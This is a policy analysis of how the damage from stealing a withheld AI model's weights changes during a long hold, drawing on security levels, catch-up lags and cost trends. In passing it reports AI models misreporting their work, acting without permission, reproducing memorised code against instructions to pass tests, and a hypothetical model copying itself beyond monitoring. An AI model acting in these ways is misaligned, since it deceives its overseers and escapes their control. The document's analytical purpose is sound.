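# How the Damage from Stealing a Withheld AI Model Changes Over a Long Pause

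## Withheld models and the argument that time reduces the damage from theft

A withheld AI model is a finished model that its developer keeps from general release, usually because of worries about safety or misuse. The time it is withheld, called a hold, may last weeks, months or, in principle, years. During a hold, other developers may well build something as good, so a theft in the second year might do less damage than a theft in the first month. If this reasoning is sound, the developer could perhaps relax its security as time passes, which would save money and speed up research.

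### What weights are and why a copy is enough

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step as the network processes huge amounts of text and other data. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, and for the largest models they fill terabytes of storage.

Producing a model's weights costs a great deal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A developer also needs training data and the methods its researchers have worked out. Someone with a copy of the weights can skip all of this. According to RAND, they need only the model's architecture, which is the structural plan into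 which the weights fit, and computing hardware to run the model. The architecture is a small amount of information known to many employees, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than ten trillion words of output.

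A stolen copy also escapes the developer's controls. When a company sells access to a model over the internet, requests pass through its servers, where it can filter them, keep records and cut off abusers. A thief can run the weights on other machines without these controls, and no one can recall the copy. RAND cited a Meta language model that leaked permanently in 2023, when it was among the strongest in existence, and a possible second case in early 2024 involving the French company Mistral.

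Some developers deliberately publish the weights of their models, and anyone can then download these open-weight models. RAND observes that once a model's weights are public, guarding particular copies no longer has any value.

### What a developer does when it withholds a model

A company can sell a model to millions of people and still keep its weights secret, because customers see only the answers. A developer that withholds a model also denies the public access to it, but may still use it in-house or open it to a small group of outsiders. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models this way because of cybersecurity fears. The weights of a withheld model may therefore be on servers that staff use every day. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists some of the protections the company applies internally to that model and similar ones, including stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints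 (saved copies of a model's weights), and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. The evaluation tests whether the model follows its developers' intentions.

Withholding is also different from pausing, although the two often occur together. A pause stops or slows the building of more capable models. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It kept certain larger training runs on hold for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. A withheld model already exists and works, so a thief could use it at once. By August, both Anthropic and OpenAI had withheld models or were doing so, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026).

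A month later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where this might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable.

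Shelving a model leaves its weights in existence unless the company deletes them, and it sets no date after which they no longer need guarding. The company's own later releases can also overtake the shelved model. OpenAI had started selling GPT-6 Astra only in the month it cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Gangwar noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI's next release could be more capable than the cancelled model.

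In the other recent case, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Fable 5 had gone on general release that week. It was a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The controls lasted less than three weeks, which gave rivals little time to catch up. An open-ended hold, which the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra may become, would give them far longer.

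### The five security levels

The security a developer needs for its model weights depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, therefore describes a system that should stop a certain class of attacker, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones who attack at random |
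| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a low-priority attempt |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and many of the world's intelligence agencies |
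| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations to which such a state gives its best people and resources |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 it asks only that someone could plausibly make that claim. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that some of the necessary work might take years. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that an SL5 Task Force has since been developing prototypes, aiming to turn SL5 into a standard that AI companies could adopt. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

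RAND states that the levels on its scale only connect security measures with the results they are likely to achieve. A developer still has to decide which level a particular model needs, and it might decide differently in the third year of a hold than in the first.

### The argument in four premises

The case for easing security over a long hold runs as follows.

1. Theft damage is the difference the stolen copy makes: the harm or advantage with it, minus what would have happened without it.
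2. During a hold, other developers reach the held model's level of capability.
3. Once they have reached it, a stolen copy makes little difference.
4. A developer should match its security to the damage that a theft would do.

Conclusion: a long hold needs less security late than early.

The conclusion is only that a theft would do less damage later in the pause than earlier. A developer acting on it could guard a model at SL5 in the first year and at SL4 in the third, which is still a demanding standard that few thieves could defeat. The argument does not address how likely a theft is.

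Premise 1 counts only the harm that the theft adds. If a criminal group uses a stolen model for fraud but could have downloaded an open-weight model that worked equally well, the theft has added no harm. Anthropic used similar reasoning against the June order, although that dispute was about misuse by customers, not theft. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the abilities demonstrated were widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the bypass gave an attacker little that was new. Estimates of added harm can be wrong because nobody can observe what would have happened without the theft, and a developer knows little about the models its rivals are keeping secret.

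Premise 2 concerns the effect of time. The weights of a held model stay as they were when training ended, unless the developer trains it further, while models elsewhere improve. Other developers can reach the same level through their own research, publications or leaks. Leaks of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, are hard to prevent. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas weights sit in a single file. A brief talk or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of these insights. A developer could therefore keep its weights safe and still lose its lead. The premise fails if the pause also binds rivals, if they lack the computing power to catch up, or if the held model depends on a method that nobody else finds.

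An example with invented numbers shows how premise 3 completes the argument. A developer withholds a model for two years, and equally good models become available elsewhere after ten months. Someone who steals the weights at the end of the first month has nine months with a model that few others can use. Someone who steals them at the end of the ninth month has one month. A thief in the twentieth month gets roughly what was already available, so by this reasoning the damage has fallen to almost nothing well before the two years are over.

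The example assumes that a stolen model is harmful only because it is ahead. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that unreleased models are especially valuable targets for China, partly because they could speed up AI research and supply training data for the next generation of Chinese models. A thief who used a copy this way in the first month might still be benefiting in the twentieth. Premise 3 fails if a copy's benefits outlast its lead, or if the developers who have caught up keep their own models out of the thief's reach.

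Premise 4 is close to what AI companies already profess. Several have published voluntary safety policies, and RAND describes security in proportion to a model's risk as a key part of them. Higher security levels also cost more and reduce productivity and convenience further, so a developer that kept a harmless model at SL5 would waste money and its researchers' time. The premise can fail because security is hard to adjust as the estimate of damage changes. Some measures take years to build, and a developer that relaxes security too early cannot get a stolen copy back.

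## What a stolen copy is worth, and which part depends on being ahead

Under premise 1, the damage from a theft is the difference the stolen copy makes, which depends on who the thief is and what they want. A government trying to build better AI may gain nothing from a model it can already match, but a criminal group may gain a lot from the same model if every other model it can get refuses to help with fraud.

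*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, discusses the likely motives. Selling public access to a stolen model looks unpromising because a state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, and the company that lost the model could release its own best one in response. Selling the weights to another government might bring in more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts this too, partly because frontier weights add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The main exception is an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. Some thefts would have nothing to do with competition. Hackers might publish the weights for ideological reasons, or a misaligned model might copy itself to computers where nobody monitors it.

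A thief can gain from a copy in five main ways, and the progress of other developers affects each of them differently.

| Gain to the thief | Does it depend on being behind? |
|---|---|
| Time saved in a race | Yes. It ends when the thief would have reached the same level anyway. |
| Faster AI research | Yes, while the theft is happening. Research already done stays with the thief. |
| Training cost saved | Only partly. It shrinks as training gets cheaper, even if nobody has caught up. |
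| Harm with safeguards removed | Only if the thief can get an equally capable model without safeguards elsewhere. |
| Secrets readable from the model | Not on capability as such. It ends when the thief learns the same methods another way. |

These gains overlap, so a developer cannot simply add them up. For example, a thief may save six months in a race because the copy sped up the thief's research.

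### Time saved in a race

Suppose a rival would reach the held model's level by its own work G months into the hold, but steals the model in month t. The time it saves is

months saved = G − t if t is less than G, and zero otherwise.

If G is 7, a theft in month 1 saves the rival six months and a theft in month 5 saves it two. A theft in month 8 saves nothing, because the rival already has an equally good model. Under this formula, each month the developer keeps the weights safe reduces the damage by one month.

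The developer can only estimate G, and this uncertainty makes late thefts more damaging than a calculation using only the average suggests. Suppose the developer thinks the rival will catch up in either month 4 or month 10, with equal probability. The average is still 7, but a theft in month 8 now saves the rival two months in half of the cases, or one month on average. The expected damage reaches zero only in month 10, the latest date the developer considers possible.

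G also depends on the thief. For a company or state that trains its own models, G is when its own work would have reached the same level. For a thief that cannot train models, it is when someone else makes an equivalent available. Banerjee's remark about open-weight models implies that G is very small for everyone, since anyone can download them. But the couple of months by which open-weight models trail the released frontier would understate G for a withheld model, which may be ahead of everything on sale. If the withheld model is four months ahead of the best released one, and open-weight models trail that one by two months, G is about six months.

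The time saved is also an upper limit, because a thief needs time to put a stolen copy to use. A thief that needs two months to get the model running and adapt its work to it would save four months, not six, by stealing it in month 1, and nothing by stealing it in month 5. *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* predicts that China will probably steal the key early models if very powerful AI arrives soon. The remaining differences between the two countries would then come mostly from computing power, adaptation time and how well each uses its models, with computing power the most important. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China steals finished weights and algorithmic secrets but still trails the United States by three to six months through 2028, and never fully closes the gap because it has less computing power. Both are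 forecasts, but they give good reason not to assume that having the weights makes a thief equal to the developer.

### Faster AI research

Some saved months are worth more than others. Banerjee imagines OpenAI using a future model, GPT-8, internally to make its AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole this model could speed up its own research by the same factor, making it much easier to overtake the leader.

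The time-saved formula can include this effect. With G at 7, a thief in month 1 has the model for six months before it would have built an equivalent. At five times the normal speed, it does 30 months' worth of research instead of six, a gain of 24 months. A thief in month 5 has two months at the higher speed and gains eight months. A theft in month 8 still gains nothing, since by then the thief's own model provides the same acceleration. The damage falls in the same proportion as before, but the amounts are four times as large. Delaying the theft from month 1 to month 5 now prevents 16 months of extra research instead of four.

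These figures assume that the thief has enough chips to run the model at the scale its researchers need, and that the whole research process speeds up. Experiments that need long training runs would not go five times as fast just because a model designs them more quickly. The thief also keeps whatever it discovers before G, so this gain can last well after the copy stops being special.

A second route to faster progress is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers use the answers of American models in this way to make faster and larger gains than they would alone (CNAS 2026). Once one of them has made these gains, others can distil from its models. Stealing a released model's weights adds less than it seems to, because developers can already buy its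 outputs. A withheld model has no public outputs, so theft may be the only way to distil from it.

Distilling a stolen model should help a thief most when the thief's own models are clearly worse. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for developers with little computing power to keep up: improving algorithms and data faster than their richer rivals, replicating those rivals' innovations, and using their models, for instance to generate training data. Only the first gives them a chance of overtaking the frontier. The other two mainly help them catch up, although a developer that has caught up is better placed to overtake later.

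### The cost of training a replacement

A thief also avoids the cost of training the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) valued stolen weights at the cost of training an equally capable model. This cost had been falling about fourfold a year, as developers found methods that needed less computation and chips became cheaper. At that rate, if a held model would cost $1 billion to reproduce when the hold begins, stealing it would save $250 million after one year, $62.5 million after two and $15.6 million after three.

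Stealing the model saves the thief the cost of training an equivalent one, so the saving shrinks as training gets cheaper, even if no rival has trained such a model. The saving can also disappear suddenly. If a developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model in the fourth month, it falls to zero because anyone can download that model.

Ord's argument assumed that the amount of computation used to train a model would level off at about that of GPT-4. Developers would instead spend a hundred times more on inference, running the finished model for longer on each task. A thief would also have to pay to run the model, and at the scale of a leading company this would cost far more than training it.

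The plateau in training compute lasted for a while, but only for some models. Most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because new techniques applied after the main stage of training brought better returns. Epoch AI expected growth to resume, and the largest runs had never stopped growing. It estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the most of any known run. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos at around 10²⁷, roughly on the long-term trend, but this is speculation based on the company's total computing supply. By November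 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still showed training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year and training costs growing 3.5-fold.

Continued growth in training costs matters less for a withheld model than for the developer's next one. The withheld model's capabilities are fixed, so the cost of reproducing them keeps falling whatever newer models cost. A plateau in training costs would have limited the value of the next model. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a developer that withholds a $1 billion model and trains a successor a year later has, by Ord's measure, one model worth $250 million to a thief and another worth $3.5 billion.

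The rate of decline is much less certain than Ord's single figure suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study which found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. RAND uses a figure of about three. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of ten, with an 80% probability that the true figure is between two and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach each capability level, and estimates a factor of about 60.

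These figures cover only better methods and data. Chip performance per dollar also grows by a factor of 1.49 each year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Multiplying the two effects raises RAND's factor of three to about 4.5, close to Ord's factor of four. The table applies Epoch AI's low-end rate, Ord's rate, and Epoch AI's best guess, in that order, to the same $1 billion model.

| Annual fall in the cost of a replacement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
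|---|---|---|---|
| About 3-fold (methods 2-fold, with chips) | $336 million | $113 million | $38 million |
| 4-fold (Ord) | $250 million | $62.5 million | $15.6 million |
| About 15-fold (methods 10-fold, with chips) | $67 million | $4.5 million | $0.3 million |

At MIRI's rate, the same model would cost about $1,400 to reproduce after three years, which is hard to believe. The highest estimates may fit short periods of rapid imitation, but they shouldn't be extended over a long hold.

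There are also reasons to expect a slower decline for a withheld model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains from better algorithms depend strongly on the scale of training. At a small scale, ten years of progress may have cut the compute required only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for large models. A rival that cannot afford large runs would then benefit much less from the methods that make those runs efficient. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better training data, including data generated by other models. In an early case, distillation preserved 97% of a language model's abilities with 3% of the original compute. Rivals cannot distil from a model they have no access to, and if the withheld model is far ahead, no model on the market can replace it as a source.

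The cost of the final training run also leaves out the experiments that come before it. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, whereas OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025 was about $9 billion. A follower can avoid some of those experiments by copying published methods, but a thief with finished weights avoids all of them for that model. Ord's method therefore works best as a lower bound on what the copy is worth to a thief that could train a model itself. It is of little use for a criminal group with no training team, which could not have made the model at any of these prices.

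### Harm without safeguards, and secrets in the weights

The other two gains depend less on capability than on access to the weights. A developer trains its models to refuse certain requests, but someone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as possible uses of a model altered this way. For these purposes, a rival's equally capable model is not a substitute if it refuses the same requests and its owner monitors what customers do. An open-weight model is a better substitute because users can remove its safeguards.

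In the time-saved formula, G must therefore be later for misuse than for the race. Suppose a competing company matches the held model in month 7 and keeps its own weights secret, while an equivalent open-weight model appears in month 12. A theft in month 8 saves the competitor no time, but it gives someone planning an attack four months with a tool they could not otherwise get. A stolen model can still do harm after month 12, and showing that the theft added nothing to that harm requires a separate argument.

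If ideologically motivated hackers published the weights, they would bring that second date forward for everybody at once. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish the weights, because other governments would hold those states responsible. The developer could prove where the model came from, for example by training it to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase.

A stolen copy also has the model's faults. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more likely to act without permission, and a thief would have the same problem, probably with less ability to detect it. If the model escapes by copying itself, the damage comes from an AI system acting without supervision. A competitor's progress might help defenders respond, but it would not make the escape harmless.

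RAND notes that access to weights can also expose some of the algorithmic innovations behind a model. Banerjee is more doubtful, arguing that weights show the architecture and little else unless the developer trained the model on internal documents, in which case a thief could extract trade secrets by asking the model questions. A reader of the post replied that current frontier models do not disclose how they were trained, and that internal documents are probably not in their training data. The reader added that weights saved together with the program that uses them would show more of the design than a bare list of numbers.

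The thief stops gaining from the stolen model's methods once it learns them elsewhere, which can happen before or after its own models catch up. For example, a thief may catch up by spending more on computing and still benefit from a method that needs less of it. Stealing the weights may nevertheless add little damage because, as Banerjee points out, attackers good enough to steal them have probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too.

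### How quickly buyers abandon an older model

Ord calculated what a model would cost to replace. Another way to value a model is to look at what people will pay for it once they have alternatives. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) does this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major AI company. Developers can switch models by editing one short piece of text in their programs.

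The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers, week by week from February 2024 to October 2026. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed most of them from archived web pages. They calculated each version's weekly revenue by multiplying the number of tokens it processed by its posted price, then divided that by the platform's total paid revenue for the week. They measured capability by combining test scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation. They counted a version as frontier if it was in the top tenth of available models when it launched, and measured its decline from the fourth week, after the first rush of adoption.

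The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. Zhang and colleagues' central estimate across their different measures was a 96% fall in a year. Developers usually kept selling a version for about 16 months, by which time it had about 1% of its peak share.

The weights of a version do not change after release, so it does not lose share by deteriorating. One estimate of where the share goes uses a comparison group of versions that were at least 26 weeks old and had not changed in price. It assumes that the group's appeal stayed constant, so any fall in the group's share shows how many buyers newer models attracted. By this estimate, newer versions from other developers took about four fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending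 on how readily buyers stay with one company. The estimate is based on only 28 versions, and the rivals' part falls to 53% if the comparison group is limited to versions at least a year old. Competition is then still the largest cause, but by a much smaller margin.

A simple formula describes the process:

rate of decline = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is how strongly buyers respond to differences in capability, s is the version's current share and g is how fast the alternatives improve. For programming, θ is 3.03 and g is 1.04 a year, while s is small enough to make little difference. Multiplying θ by g gives a little over 3 a year, which means the version loses about 6% of its remaining share each week. The measured decline was faster, at about 8% a week, which halves the share in nine weeks. The formula does not include age, so if the alternatives stopped improving, g would be zero and the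 version would keep its share however old it was.

This supports the idea that much of a model's commercial value comes from being ahead, and that rivals can take that value away within months. But in the same study, a frontier version took 29 weeks to lose half of its share in role-play and showed no decline in translation over the first year, although the formula had predicted a fall of about 3% a week for translation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adoption in translation continues for most of the first year and hides a later decline, though an older model may also be good enough for translation.

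Revenue in dollars fell far less than revenue share. The platform's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. This figure understates the fall, because it leaves out versions that developers had already withdrawn and because the platform grew faster than the industry. If the platform had grown only as fast as the largest AI companies' revenue, the fall would have been between 67% and 78%. Even so, people can continue to find a model useful after it has lost nearly all of its market share.

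Market share is an imperfect guide to what a stolen model is worth. OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, and the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own consumer products. A model one standard deviation more capable gets about fifteen times the share, so a collapse in share may reflect only a small gap in what two models can do. If a model could help an attacker break into a hospital's network in January, it can probably still do so in December, when most programmers have moved to something better.

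More importantly, thieves do not have the same choices as these customers. Someone who can openly buy a newer model has little reason to use an old stolen one for ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year, mostly because new models offered more for the money. The cost of running the same old weights falls mainly as chips improve, by about a third a year at Epoch AI's rate. If both started at the same cost, after two years the old model would cost about five times as much to run as a new one of equal capability. An attacker might still pay the difference if the new model's seller would refuse or report them.

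The study also covers only models that were on sale. A withheld model earns no revenue, and its main value to a rival may be in research that never reaches a market. The revenue data are most useful for estimating what a thief could earn by selling access, which Banerjee considers a poor reason to steal weights.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how quickly a developer's lead in capability shrinks, which is closer to a measure of research value. When a new release put a developer ahead of the other leading companies, that lead shrank by roughly 40% to 50% a year, far more slowly than the 96% annual loss of share for a single version. They attribute the difference to what a developer carries into its next models, such as data, methods and infrastructure. A thief who copies only the weights gets some of this indirectly, by distilling from the model or using it for research. A thief who also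 takes the code and training data gets assets that keep their value longer than the model does.

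## How quickly other developers reach a held model's level

How much a theft matters in a given month depends on G, the date by which others would have reached the held model's level anyway. Nobody can observe G during a hold, but researchers have measured the corresponding lag for released models many times, usually by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Most recent estimates are between three and ten months.

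### Computing a catch-up lag

The usual way to measure catch-up lag is to take a later model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and find the earliest model that scored at least as well. The lag is the time between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The first closed model on sale to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out since. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

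This calculation looks back from today's open-weight model to its closed equivalent. A developer starting a hold needs to know how long others will take to reach its model's current level, which can be a very different number. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. No open-weight model had reached 368, so the lag figures did not yet include the time needed to match it. If an exceptional model takes two years to match, that lag will enter the figures only after the two years are over.

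Epoch AI's general measurements show the same problem. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of frontier open-weight models at three months, or about seven points on the index. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, or eight points. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier had been rising by only 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace it takes about seven months to gain eight points.

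Closed models advance in jumps, which helps explain the mismatch. Suppose a new closed model raises the record from 150 to 156. An open-weight model that later scores 151 counts as having caught up with it, although it is still five points short. The seven-month figure is the better guide for a developer holding the model that scored 156.

### Why the measurements disagree

Anthropic restricted its Mythos models because of fears about hacking, so the lag in hacking ability matters more for that kind of hold than the lag in general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks, and in July 2026 its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate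 on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity. The table compares both results with the general figures.

| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General index, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| Nine public benchmarks, mid-2026 | 4 to 6 months |
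| Eight private benchmarks, mid-2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking tests, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

Private benchmarks, whose owners do not publish the questions, show the longest lags. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, or accidentally leave the benchmark's questions in the training data. The score then overstates how well the model does on other tasks.

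*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example in which Irregular, a security company, asked the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find weaknesses that testers had planted in open-source programs. Code recalled from memory contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so this does not prove that open-weight models' scores are more inflated than those of closed models.

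The private figures also have biases, which make the gap look wider than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had access to material from supposedly private benchmarks. Even so, eight to ten months is probably the better guide to how long a held model keeps its lead in real work, because nobody can prepare for real work as precisely as for a published test.

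The lag also depends on the skill. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in general ability and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in hacking. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it was about six months behind in general ability and four months behind in hacking. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, lagged more in hacking than in general ability. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. In 41 attempts to build exploits, which are working attacks on software weaknesses, it never achieved the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, reported that the best models achieved this 20 times out of 41 on average. One possible explanation, according to the news site The Decoder, is that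 Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects.

Even within hacking, the measured lag differs between short and long tasks. AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning as well as from lack of hacking skill.

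The choice of benchmarks can double the measured lag behind the same closed model. By Raschka's count, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. OpenAI had launched o1-preview, its first reasoning model, 130 days earlier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, compared the two models on different tests and found R1 clearly behind. On those tests, DeepSeek matched o1-preview only with an updated R1 in May, eight and a half months after o1-preview's launch.

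Scores are uncertain as well. Epoch AI gives the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6 (confidence interval 148.4 to 159.3). That interval includes the scores of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. The score alone therefore doesn't establish whether Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind the frontier or level with it. Averages over many models are more reliable, but a developer deciding about one held model will often have only one or two rivals to compare it with.

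Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight developers took to match the first closed model of each. They took 8.5 months in the second era and 4.8 in the third, each time about half as long as in the era before. AISI's figures for the lag in hacking also fell. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, and across the 17 public and private benchmarks the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues' three eras are too few to establish a pattern, and their result depends on which model opens each era. For a long hold, it is safer to assume that the lag will stay roughly the same than that it will keep halving.

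### The time models spend unreleased

All of these measurements count from the date a closed model became publicly available. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that the Mythos model behind Claude Fable 5 finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5 came out.

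To compare finished models instead of released ones, the lag needs a correction:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's wait before release − follower's wait before release

Amazon published Ergo 175 days after the release of Fable 5. Adding the 114 days gives a lag of 289 days, or nine and a half months, minus however long Amazon had Ergo before publishing it. If American companies spend more time on safety testing than their Chinese competitors, the correction will usually make the lag longer. It could also make the lag shorter, because a rival may have reached the held model's level in private. A theft by that rival would then matter less than the public figures suggest.

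The correction does not cover a model that its developer never releases, because outsiders have no score from which to measure the lag. Other developers also cannot learn from such a model's answers. For both reasons, lags between released models probably underestimate the lag for withheld ones. The developer can measure this lag better than outsiders can, because it can run its held model and each new open-weight model through the same tests.

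### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected many other models to gain this ability and wanted to give defenders a head start. The defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

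Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. If progress had been smooth, other developers would have reached its level around November.

OpenAI came close much sooner. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI counts the results of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. On a 32-step range called The Last Ones, Mythos completed every step in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the models differ on this range. GPT-5.5 did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower. These results do not show that GPT-5.5 fully matched Mythos Preview, but they put it only weeks behind. OpenAI could not have built such a model in the few weeks after Anthropic's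 announcement, so it must already have been far along in developing it.

In June, Anthropic itself released Fable 5. The Decoder article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls it the first public model in the Mythos class. Customers could use it only with Anthropic's safeguards in place.

Open-weight models took longer. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested as of summer 2026, was at the level of closed models from before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that this result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, whose weights were released soon after, failed all 41 of its attempts at the most severe kind of exploit. These results do not support the claim that freely available models had already closed the gap, which *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made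 in late June.

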